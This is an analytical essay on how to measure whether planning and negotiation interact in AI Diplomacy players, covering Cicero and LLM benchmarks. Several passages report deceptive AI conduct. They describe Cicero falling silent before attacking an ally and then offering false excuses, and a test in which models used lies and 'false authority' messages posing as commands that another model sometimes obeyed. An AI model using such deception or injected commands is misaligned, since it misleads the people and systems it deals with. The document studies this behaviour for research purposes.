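Every method of strengthening or weakening a capability has unintended effects. For a player built from modules, the obvious method is to remove one. In Liu's experiment, the component that provided tools also told the agent how to submit an answer, so removing it took away those instructions too. Configurations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, and Liu acknowledges that the missing instructions account for part of the gap. The rest of the system may also compensate for the missing module. *PublicAgent* (2025) removed one specialised agent at a time from a data-analysis system and let the coordinating agent take over its work. This measures how much better the specialist is than the coordinator at that work, which may be far less than the capability contributes.

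Replacing a module with a weaker one leaves the agent's structure in place. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, built agents from modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and ran each module on either a small default model or the model under test, in all 16 combinations. But the swap can also accidentally change how well the modules work together. If the small model misreads a good plan written by the model under test, strong planning will look useless.

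Yang and colleagues summarise their results with Shapley values, which average what a module adds over all combinations of the other modules. This divides credit fairly but hides the interaction, because with two factors each one's Shapley value includes half of it. Players A and B therefore have the same values, four centres for planning and two for messages. To see the interaction, readers need the average for each condition.

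Forbidding messages in Diplomacy doesn't change the other rules, but allowing or forbidding them does change a language model's prompt. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the instructions for the messaging condition add a phase to every round, describe messages as tools for influencing behaviour, and warn that the other side may not do what it says. A model might play differently because of the warning, even if the messages themselves were useless. A placebo can separate some of these effects. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) included games in which copies of Cicero sent random messages taken from old games, so their opponents still received text, but it had little to do with the position.

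An experimenter can also tell a model to plan more carefully or negotiate harder. This works on any model, but the effect of the instruction is hard to separate from the effect of its wording. Zhang and colleagues changed only the list of tools between conditions, keeping the agent's role and general guidelines the same. Liu wrote three equivalent versions of the prompts. In every version, tools alone beat the full set of components, but the margin ranged from 3% to 20%, and the ranking of six configurations changed a great deal between versions. It is therefore worth running several wordings of each condition, so that the uncertainty includes the variation between them.

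Activation steering can strengthen or weaken one behaviour, but it often changes others too. The experimenter adds a fixed direction to the numbers inside a network while it runs. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three small open models and measured the effect on 67. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Much of the pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so steering persuasion might mostly change message length. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects generally grow with stronger steering, and that no steering method beat plain prompting once the tests covered a broad range of side effects.

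These side effects are changes in one capability when the experimenter alters another. They differ from interactions in the formula, which concern a score that depends on both capabilities. Two capabilities can also have opposite side effects on each other. Steering one of Ong's models towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Experimenters can detect side effects with isolated tests, such as planning puzzles given before and after weakening a player's persuasion. If the player's planning score also drops, the four conditions no longer vary one capability at a time.

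Finally, an experimenter can save one position and replay it many times under each condition, as Duffy and colleagues do in what they call Critical State Analysis. Replaying holds the board and the history constant while one of the other methods alters a capability. It needs about one-eightieth of the text processing of full games, but it leaves out the later part of the game. A sacrifice that brings a gain three turns later looks like a mistake if the replay stops after one turn, so short replays tend to undervalue planning and overvalue a promise that the player is about to break.

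### Comparing models that already differ

When changing a capability is too difficult, researchers often compare models that already differ in it. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) added negotiation to Diplomacy games and found that it often disrupted the play of o1, a strong planner, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. The experimenters varied negotiation but not planning. The two models come from different companies and differ in many ways, any of which might explain why one handles negotiation better.

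A significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another don't establish that the two effects differ. Suppose messages reduce one model's centre count by 2 and another's by 1, each with a standard error of 0.9. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 1 centre with a standard error of about 1.3, which could easily be due to chance.

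Testing many models reduces the noise, but a third variable may still explain an apparent interaction. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a stress-reduction programme that worked better for women, who were also more neurotic on average. The programme seemed to help neurotic people more, although neuroticism itself made no difference. Controlling for gender barely changed this misleading result, which disappeared only when the analysis let the programme's effect differ by gender. Similarly, general ability could explain why models with high planning scores gain more from messages. An analyst would have to let the effect of messages vary with general ability too, which may leave little to analyse. The raw pattern is still useful for deciding which model to send into a negotiation, but it doesn't show that improving a model's planning would make its messages more effective.

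Comparing correlations can also mislead. Suppose that, across models, one standard deviation of planning skill is worth two centres both with and without messages. If other influences on the score have a standard deviation of 1.5 centres without messages and 3.5 with them, the correlation between planning and centres falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This drop occurs because negotiation has made the results less predictable, but it could be mistaken for evidence that negotiation has made planning less important.

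### Why interactions need so many games

Suppose the experimenter plays *n* independent games in each of the four conditions, and scores within a condition have standard deviation σ. Each of the four averages then has variance σ²/*n*. Variances add up even when we subtract one average from another, so

Var(I) = 4σ²/*n*, and the standard error of I is 2σ/√*n*.

The main effect of messages uses the same four averages but takes the mean of the two gains instead of their difference:

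M = ½[(Y<sub>11</sub> − Y<sub>10</sub>) + (Y<sub>01</sub> − Y<sub>00</sub>)].

Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so M has a variance of σ²/*n* and a standard error of σ/√*n*. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of games, it takes four times as many games to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect, or to detect an interaction as large as the main effect.

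An effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. If scores have a standard deviation of four centres from game to game, detecting a main effect of two centres requires 32 games per condition, while detecting an interaction of the same size requires 126 per condition, or about 500 games in total.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that interactions are often half as large as main effects, which raises the factor from four to 16. Measuring an interaction of one centre would then take about 2,000 games. The factor of 16 depends on this assumption, and an actual interaction may be larger or smaller than half the main effect. For player B, the interaction is twice the main effect of messages, so the same number of games would be enough to measure both.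 But a study with just enough games to detect a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and if it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

Liu's data include a likely case of such exaggeration. In the first run, structured reasoning and self-reflection each lowered the score of an agent with tools, but adding both nearly restored it. Those four scores give an interaction of +0.126, which Liu singled out as the largest in the data, but the averages over ten runs give +0.045.

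### Seats, opponents and repeated turns

The derivation assumes independent observations, and wargames produce few of them. Turns from the same game are correlated because a player who is winning in one turn is usually still winning in the next. If an experimenter scores *m* turns per game and the scores of any two turns in a game have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the turns were independent. With 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times as large, so the 20 turns carry about as much information as three independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same effect in ordinary benchmarks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

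Replays of a saved position have the same weakness. More replays average out the randomness in the model's play but not the variation between positions. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats repeated answers to one question as a cluster. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Collecting six answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by 5/9, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 2/3. After the first few replays, an experimenter who wants a conclusion about Diplomacy in general should usually spend the money on new positions.

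The country a model plays affects its score, because some of the seven countries are easier to play than others. In games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that France's expected score was 2.8 centres higher than Russia's. If one condition played France instead of Russia in four extra games out of ten, its average would rise by 1.1 centres, which is as large as many interactions worth looking for. Wongkamjan and colleagues assigned countries at random. Duffy and colleagues always had the tested model play France against the same six opponents, which reduces noise, but the result may not hold for other countries or opponents.

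Players in the same game also affect each other's scores, since they compete for the same centres. If a player who can send messages takes a centre from one who can't, the gap between them grows by two even though each score changes by only one. An experimenter who compares them within that game will overestimate what messages would add if everyone could send them.

Playing in blocks is therefore safer. Each block fixes the seat, the opponents and the starting position, and contains one game in each of the four conditions. France's advantage is present in all four games, so it largely cancels out when the experimenter calculates I for the block. The standard error is the standard deviation of I across blocks divided by the square root of the number of blocks. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, couldn't use blocks when it compared a feature called "voice" switched on and off,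 because the two settings came from separate runs of 600 and 240 episodes per model. For one model, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.008 to +0.066, so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

Blocks don't remove the opponent's influence on the results, however. A thousand games against six copies of one model still test a player against only one kind of opponent, whose gullibility or suspicion affects every block. *PieArena* has each model negotiate against itself, so a stronger opponent can't explain a poor score. But under that rule, swapping in a better planner also improves the opponent's planning. To find out whether messages help strong planners in general, an experimenter has to repeat the four conditions against several kinds of opponent and treat each kind, rather than each game, as the independent unit.

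## Did Cicero win at Diplomacy by planning or by negotiating?

Cicero dates from 2022, but it is still the clearest example of a Diplomacy player whose planning and language experimenters can change separately. It needed its planner against every kind of opponent researchers tried. Its messages helped it a great deal with some players and hardly at all with others. None of the experiments below tested a silent Cicero against people who could talk, so its wins over people remain partly unexplained.

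### From a plan to a message

Cicero's planner starts by predicting the other players' orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes each prediction as a compromise between what a person would probably do and what would serve that person best. For each player *i*, the planner looks for a policy π<sub>i</sub>, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, that maximises

U<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>).

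Here u<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected score given everyone else's policies. The anchor τ<sub>i</sub> is a prediction made from the board and the conversation by a model that imitates human players. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the policy departs from the anchor, and λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other policies stay fixed, the best policy chooses each set of orders *a* with probability proportional to τ<sub>i</sub>(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score from those orders.

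Suppose Cicero plays Germany and Italy's player has agreed to attack Marseilles. Based on the conversation, the imitation model gives the attack a probability of 80%. But Italy would do 0.05 better by staying put, on a scale where a whole game is worth 1. With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack is 77%, so Cicero mostly relies on what Italy's player said. With λ at 0.03 the chance is 43%, and with λ at 0.001 it is almost zero. Cicero samples λ from six values across this range because some opponents do what they said they would and others don't. It then picks the orders with the highest expected score given its predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said.

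Once Cicero has chosen the orders it plans to play, it passes them to its language model as part of what Meta calls an intent. The intent also contains the orders Cicero would like the message's recipient to play. Cicero picks these from the orders the recipient seems reasonably likely to play, choosing the ones that help Cicero most. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta trained it on 12.9 million messages from human games, labelled with the orders they implied. An intent in which Italy attacks Marseilles would therefore produce a message asking Italy's player to do so. Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message.

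Several filters then check the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in the games against people they rejected 53% of candidates. Another filter removes messages that would make Cicero's intended orders look less likely. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's orders and how much that would harm Cicero's position. When the stakes are high enough, it drops the worst three of eight candidates. This filter is there because an honest message to a player Cicero plans to attack can reveal the attack.

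### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Each player's score was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so the average score was 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

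A planner alone could have produced a lead of that size. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports on 200 no-press games in which 62 people played against Diplodocus, a closely related planner that uses no language. Its two versions had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. But in full-press games, people can use messages to team up against a silent player, so we can't infer from Diplodocus's success how a silent Cicero would have done in the league.

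Talking changed Cicero's orders in the league games. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* compares the orders Cicero played with those it would have played before any conversation that turn. It counts the support moves, to or from Cicero, that matched a move Cicero or another player actually made. Conversation raised the count from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players. Cicero was therefore coordinating through talk, though less than people do. Nobody knows how much of its 25.8% score came from the extra half a support per game.

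### Three speakers among seven copies

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate language from strategy by having copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games. In each game, three of the seven copies, chosen at random, could send messages and the other four could not. Those three could use full natural language in 60 games and could send only messages about game actions in another 60. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched by sender, recipient and year.

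Speakers did best when their messages were only about actions, gaining 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gave an advantage of 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that tactics, not communication, drive Cicero's performance.

The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weak support for it. France's advantage comes from its position on the map, and the planner was the same in all 180 games. The figures therefore show that language mattered less than the choice of country, not that it mattered less than planning. With only one planner, they also can't show whether language and planning interact. The interval is also consistent with a useful effect. Seven players share at most 34 centres, so 0.9 centres would be nearly a fifth of the average player's holding.

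Copies of Cicero may also learn unusually little from one another's messages. Each predicts the others' orders with much the same procedure that they use to choose them, so its predictions may be good before they exchange any messages. Cicero's design also limits the value of talk, because it treats conversation as information about the current turn's orders and doesn't model how a message will affect a relationship later in the game. A player that could build trust over several game years might gain much more from the same messages.

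### Opponents who are easy to talk round

The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports a more informative experiment, because Meta varied planning as well as messages. In each matchup, one agent played 280 games against six identical opponents. Meta compared Cicero with an imitation agent, which predicts what a strong human player would write and order but does no planning of its own. The table shows each agent's average score against six imitation agents.

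| Agent | No messages sent | Normal messages | About four times as many messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.4% |
| Imitation agent | 1.1% | 14.3% | 23.6% |

The first two columns give the four conditions needed to calculate an interaction. Normal messages added 18.3 points for Cicero and 13.2 for the imitation agent, so the interaction is +5.1 points. If Meta's published margins are standard errors, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.1 and is probably not due to chance. On a logarithmic scale, however, the interaction is strongly negative, because normal messages multiplied Cicero's score by 2.3 and the imitation agent's by 13. Going from normal to frequent messages added twice as many points for Cicero as for the imitation agent, but multiplied both scores by about 1.6. Good planning therefore made messages worth more points, but these scores don't show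 whether the two capabilities influence each other, because the answer depends on the scale.

The imitation agent also chooses its intents by imitation, so replacing Cicero with it changes the content of the messages as well as the quality of the orders. Comparing the rows of the table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

Against these opponents, planning and talking were about equally important. Replacing Cicero with the imitation agent lowered the score by 17.7 points, and silencing Cicero lowered it by 18.3. Against six copies of Cicero, planning mattered more. The imitation agent scored 4.5%, or 9.8 points below an equal share, while a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored incoming ones in its planning scored 10.5%, or 3.8 points below. Sending four times as many messages raised Cicero's score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which Meta regards as negligible.

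The imitation agents were so responsive because they had learned from human games, in which players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. The agents therefore became friendly towards anyone who wrote a lot. In one position, the imitation model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia's player then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had made no such agreement, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. Cicero's planner protects against this trick because it also evaluates whether the move would be good for England.

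The content of the messages made little difference against these opponents. Expert players judged that intents raised the share of Cicero's messages that were consistent with its plan from 83% to 93%, and the share that were especially good from 29% to 37%. Yet when Meta removed the intents and all the filters, Cicero's score against the imitation agents rose slightly, to 35.5%, because more messages got through. Against six copies of Cicero, the same change made no measurable difference. A test of message quality alone would therefore have shown an improvement from intents that did not lead to higher scores in either kind of game.

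People are presumably harder to fool than the imitation agents and less predictable to Cicero than its own copies, so neither set of results can substitute for games against people.

### Tying words to orders

To tell whether a message between Cicero and a person had changed a move, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked each human player to enter planned orders before negotiation began, and logged Cicero's intents at the same point. Together with the messages and final orders, these records show what each player planned, said and did.

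A program had to extract the moves from the messages. The researchers used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence, and annotated 8,878 utterances from earlier games. About half contained no move. A parser trained on these annotations scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators, up from 22.8 before training on Diplomacy data.

Let I<sub>j</sub> be player *j*'s initial orders and F<sub>j</sub> the final ones. The two definitions are then short:

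- Player *i* breaks a commitment to *j* if *i* promises an action *a*, or agrees to *j*'s proposal of it, and *a* is not in F<sub>i</sub>.
- Player *i* persuades *j* if *i* suggests an action *a* to *j*, and *a* is in F<sub>j</sub> but not in I<sub>j</sub>.

In their example, England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. England's player offers to support the German fleet's move into Sweden, from where it could take St Petersburg from Russia. Germany's player agrees. The program's record depends on where the German fleet was originally headed and where it ends up.

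| Germany's initial order | Germany's final order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | England persuaded Germany |
| North Sea | Norway, attacking England | Germany broke a commitment |
| North Sea | Denmark, to guard against France | Germany broke a commitment |
| Sweden | Sweden | Neither |

The third row may involve no deceit, since Germany's player might have become worried about France and forgotten to tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count it anyway, because England may have relied on the promise. Their definition of persuasion also misclassifies some cases. If Russia's player had insulted Germany's player and so provoked the move to Sweden, the move would still count as persuasion by England. It would not count if Germany's player had already planned to enter Sweden and England's message kept them from changing their mind.

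This second gap may work against Cicero in particular. Cicero tends to suggest moves the recipient already seems likely to make, and a suggestion that matches the recipient's initial orders cannot count as successful persuasion.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Negotiation lasted ten minutes per turn. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew that an AI was taking part.

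Cicero won 20 of the games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. It averaged more centres than people did when playing each of the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

Cicero won despite being less persuasive than human players. Both people and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but people's suggestions to other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's.

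| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion, share of attempts | Broken commitments, share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

These figures are the best evidence in the paper that Cicero's strength lay in its planning. They also help explain the self-play games, because copies of Cicero changed one another's orders even less often than they changed people's. But messages can still be useful even if they rarely persuade, because a player who talks a neighbour out of an attack at the decisive moment may need to succeed only once.

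The comparison with people is also not quite fair to Cicero's language, because players may have rejected its proposals after recognising it as an AI, regardless of what the proposals said. When Meta tested an earlier agent in no-press games, some players reported trying to identify it so that they could attack it. In the 24 games, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. By their own annotations, people lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to one another.

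It is less clear how well players could identify Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of AIs that players caught. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and they conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably. However, about two-thirds of a person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures how well players spotted Cicero, someone who accused every opponent would also have scored about 0.8. The score may therefore have risen partly because players became more willing to accuse, as well as because their judgement improved.

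The figures on deception need even more caution. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The program caught 20 of these, a recall of 0.71, but it also wrongly flagged 19 messages, a precision of 0.51. It therefore flagged 0.4% of the messages without a broken commitment, which is nearly as large as the difference between Cicero's deception rate towards people and people's deception rate towards Cicero. If the parser misreads people's short and vague replies more often than Cicero's, the difference could be an artefact. The program for detecting persuasion was better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, so parser errors alone are unlikely to explain why people persuaded each other twice as often.

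### Silence before an attack

Neither definition covers a player who deceives by saying nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero. He recalls that when Cicero had decided to attack an ally, it often stopped writing to that player, because the language model produced honest messages about the attack and the filter for strategic value rejected them all. The next turn, Cicero would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

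According to Zijlstra, the planner chose the betrayal, the filter caused the silence, and the language model generated an excuse that people often give after a silence. The benefit came from all three together. Cicero's messages would have looked largely honest if tested alone, and testing only its orders would not have shown why the victim came back. This is one developer's recollection, without counts, and some of the mechanism is uncertain. The value filter in Meta's published description drops only three of eight candidate messages, so other filters probably contributed to the silence.

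Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Meta trained Cicero to be largely honest, and its messages usually matched its plans at the time. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still classes Cicero as deceptive, because it defines deception by what a system leads others to accept, regardless of what the designers wanted.

### What talk is worth among people

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied games between people on the website that supplied Cicero's training data. They used a language model to label eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, giving reasons and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more centres that game year, with correlations from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Models that predicted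 success from the tactics were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

Meta found that the top 5% of players on the site sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Negotiation probably does matter a great deal between people, but this correlation doesn't establish that, because good players also plan better. A player who is doing well also has more offers to make and more people who want to hear them. The imitation agents had learned a similar correlation from the same site, and treating it as cause and effect made them easy to exploit.

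Other researchers have reused parts of Cicero. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) studied advice for weaker players in Diplomacy, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals likely to be deceptive. The reward model was built for planning but here helps a player judge what others say, a use that a sharp division between Cicero's planning and negotiating parts would miss.

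Duffy and colleagues cite Wongkamjan and colleagues as showing that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy, and suggest that specialised training in communication may matter less than people had thought. The first claim is a reasonable reading of the games with people, but the second goes too far, since a system that gained little from its messages may have needed better training in communication. Duffy and colleagues also mention two successors from 2024, Richelieu, which learns through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs little fine-tuning, though one could not tell from a higher win rate for either which capability had improved.

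Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a more direct test: Cicero would play people again but send only messages about moves. They planned five to ten games. With ten games and a true win rate of 83%, the standard error would be 12 percentage points, so even a large drop could be mistaken for chance variation. Detecting a 20-point drop with 80% probability would take roughly 75 games in each condition. Measuring whether planning and negotiation interact would also require a version of Cicero with a weaker planner, playing people both with and without its messages.

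## What happens when one language model both plans and negotiates?

Cicero's planner is a separate program, so Meta could compare Cicero with an agent that had no planner. An ordinary language model has no separate planner to remove, so an experimenter has to change what the model reads or score different parts of what it writes. Duffy and colleagues did both. One of their comparisons comes close to measuring an interaction, but they played far too few games to establish one.

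### From a map to a page of text

Duffy and colleagues built a harness, a program that describes each position in words, collects the model's messages and orders, and passes the orders to a standard Diplomacy engine. The description says where every unit is and who owns every supply centre. For each province the model holds, the description also lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres the model doesn't control, with a path to each. The model also receives its current goals, its private diary, the orders from earlier turns, and its own rating of every other power on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally.

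The harness therefore does some of the planning before the model starts. A person has to notice on the map that an Austrian fleet in Trieste threatens Venice, but the model is given a list that includes the fleet. This help isn't always accurate. The sample entry that Duffy and colleagues print for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia among the nearest supply centres, although Tyrolia has none. The mistake may appear only in that printed sample, but if the models received similar entries, one that made a pointless attack on Tyrolia would have been responding sensibly to wrong information.

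Each turn begins with three rounds of negotiation, in which all seven models write at the same time to whichever powers they like. Each model then writes a private summary of what the players agreed, which of those moves it intends to carry out, and how it now rates the others. The instructions for this step, which Duffy and colleagues print in an appendix, include a warning that the model will not see the full negotiation when it decides on its orders. Much of what it learned in the negotiation can therefore affect its orders only through a few sentences in its summary. A model that negotiates well but summarizes carelessly could then appear to plan badly or to lie.

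If the model takes more than 30 seconds or writes an order the engine can't accept, the harness prompts it again and eventually orders the unit to hold (stay where it is). The engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues avoided this last difficulty by having a model negotiate from a given board without writing orders. They asked it to persuade the other player to make moves that would help its own position now or later, so it still had to plan, but illegal orders could not distort the result.

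### Twenty games as France

To rank the models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The games ran until 1925 at the latest, and the score was

Score = Y<sub>alive</sub> + SC + W × (Y<sub>max</sub> − Y<sub>win</sub>).

Y<sub>alive</sub> is the year in which the model lost its last centre, or the final year if it survived. SC is its number of centres at that point, and W is 1 if it won and 0 if it didn't. The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900. France then scores 25 + 12 = 37 if it survives to 1925 with 12 centres, and 10 if it loses its last centre in 1910. A win in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

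The next table gives results for 12 models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers to the same question. The ± figures appear to be 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
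| Llama 4 Maverick | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.651, which Duffy and colleagues take as a sign that general reasoning ability carries over to strategic play. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Most of the correlation comes from the top four models in the table, which are strong on both measures. Among the other eight, it is about zero. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating but outscored six other models.

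### Did talking cost o3 its lead?

Players in these games usually become less popular as they grow, so Duffy and colleagues compared how the other powers rated the models when their forces were the same size. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even with a large army, while Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was much less popular. Yet the two scored almost the same. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 lost points because it was reluctant to take centres from its allies. If so, o3 should outscore Kimi-K2 when players can't talk.

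They ran the benchmark again without messages, and o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With messages its lead had been 0.65 points (p = 0.79). Only the first lead is statistically significant, but whether messages changed the lead depends on the difference between the two:

I = 0.65 − 3.1 = −2.45.

Duffy and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but their p-values contain enough information for a rough one. In a two-sided test based on the normal distribution, a p-value of 0.021 means that the effect is 2.31 times its standard error, and a p-value of 0.79 means that it is 0.266 times its standard error. So

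standard error without messages = 3.1 / 2.31 ≈ 1.34

standard error with messages = 0.65 / 0.266 ≈ 2.44

standard error of I = √(1.34² + 2.44²) ≈ 2.8.

The estimated interaction is smaller than its standard error. Its 95% interval runs from about −7.9 to +3.0, so messages may have lowered o3's performance relative to Kimi-K2 by as much as eight points, made no difference, or raised it by as much as three. The calculation assumes independent games and ordinary comparisons of averages. The ranking allows a partial check, because the intervals for o3 and Kimi-K2 imply a standard error of about 2.5 for the difference between the two models when messages are allowed.

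To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 2.45 points, an experimenter needs a standard error of 2.45 / 2.8 ≈ 0.88. (The 2.8 is the multiple required for 80% power. The standard error of I also happens to be 2.8.) The current standard error is about 3.2 times larger, so the experiment would need about ten times as many games. Duffy and colleagues don't give the number of games without messages, but they describe those games as the same benchmark, which suggests 20 per model. Ten times that is about 200 games in each of the four conditions, or 800 in total. If they played 10 or 40 silent games per model, the experiment would need about 180 or 250 per condition instead. Twenty full-press games with o3 cost $250, so 200 of them would have cost $2,500 at the same prices, for that condition alone. If the true interaction is half as large as the estimate, the experiment needs four times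 as many games, or about 3,200.

More games would show whether messages narrowed the lead, but not why. The comparison varies planning only to the extent that one of the two models happens to plan better. Duffy and colleagues suspect that talking held o3 back, but the lead could also have narrowed because talking helped Kimi-K2. They report only o3's lead in the silent games, not each model's score, so readers can't tell which happened. Banning messages also silences the opponents, and six copies of Devstral-Small that can't write to one another will find it harder to coordinate against whoever is ahead.

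The result does agree with *SPIN-Bench*, which found that negotiation often disrupted the play of o1, an earlier OpenAI model. This is a reason to run the larger experiment. A smaller test of the friendship explanation would be to take positions where o3 could capture a centre from a power it rates as an ally, change only the rating and the friendly messages behind it, and count how often o3 attacks.

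### Six ways to win over an enemy

Critical State Analysis, the replay method that Duffy and colleagues introduced, suits that kind of check. They replayed single phases between 30 and 120 times to test prompts and persuasion, and reported that 120 replays cost less than $10.

For the persuasion test, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in 1920 in which every other power rated Turkey as an Enemy. One model played Turkey and had a single negotiation phase to improve Turkey's standing. Mistral-Small played the other powers. The researchers told Turkey's model which method to use: reasoned argument, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a false claim of authority, in which Turkey presents its message as a command the recipient must obey. They ran each method 20 times with each of three persuaders, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini. They counted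 any change in a power's rating of Turkey away from Enemy as a success.

Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had almost no effect. Apologies and lies worked markedly better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. False authority succeeded 31% of the time, about as often as the best of the other methods, but it moved the ratings more than twice as far. If the figures are comparable, that other method must have been the apology. GPT-4.1-mini could hardly change anyone's ratings without using false authority.

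False authority fits a broad definition of persuasion, since it changes another player's attitude through communication, but it requires no understanding of what that player fears or wants, and the same words could be used in any position. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and its rivals' messages as text, and Mistral-Small sometimes failed to tell them apart. A human playing Italy would not change sides because a message from Turkey claimed to be an order. The 31% is therefore better evidence about Mistral-Small than about the models that played Turkey, and Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other targets may respond differently. In a full game, however, a centre gained by exploiting this weakness adds as much to the score as one gained through a well-judged offer.

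The experiment also measured only the label a power gave Turkey. A power can change that label from Enemy to Unfriendly and still attack, and the experiment stopped before anyone had to write orders. Planning didn't vary either, so the experiment tested persuasion in isolation. In a simple extension, an experimenter could give half of the persuaders a strong plan for Turkey, let the other powers write their next orders, and count the attacks on Turkey. If persuasion prevented more attacks when the persuader had the plan, that would be evidence that planning had made persuasion more effective.

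### Why promises break

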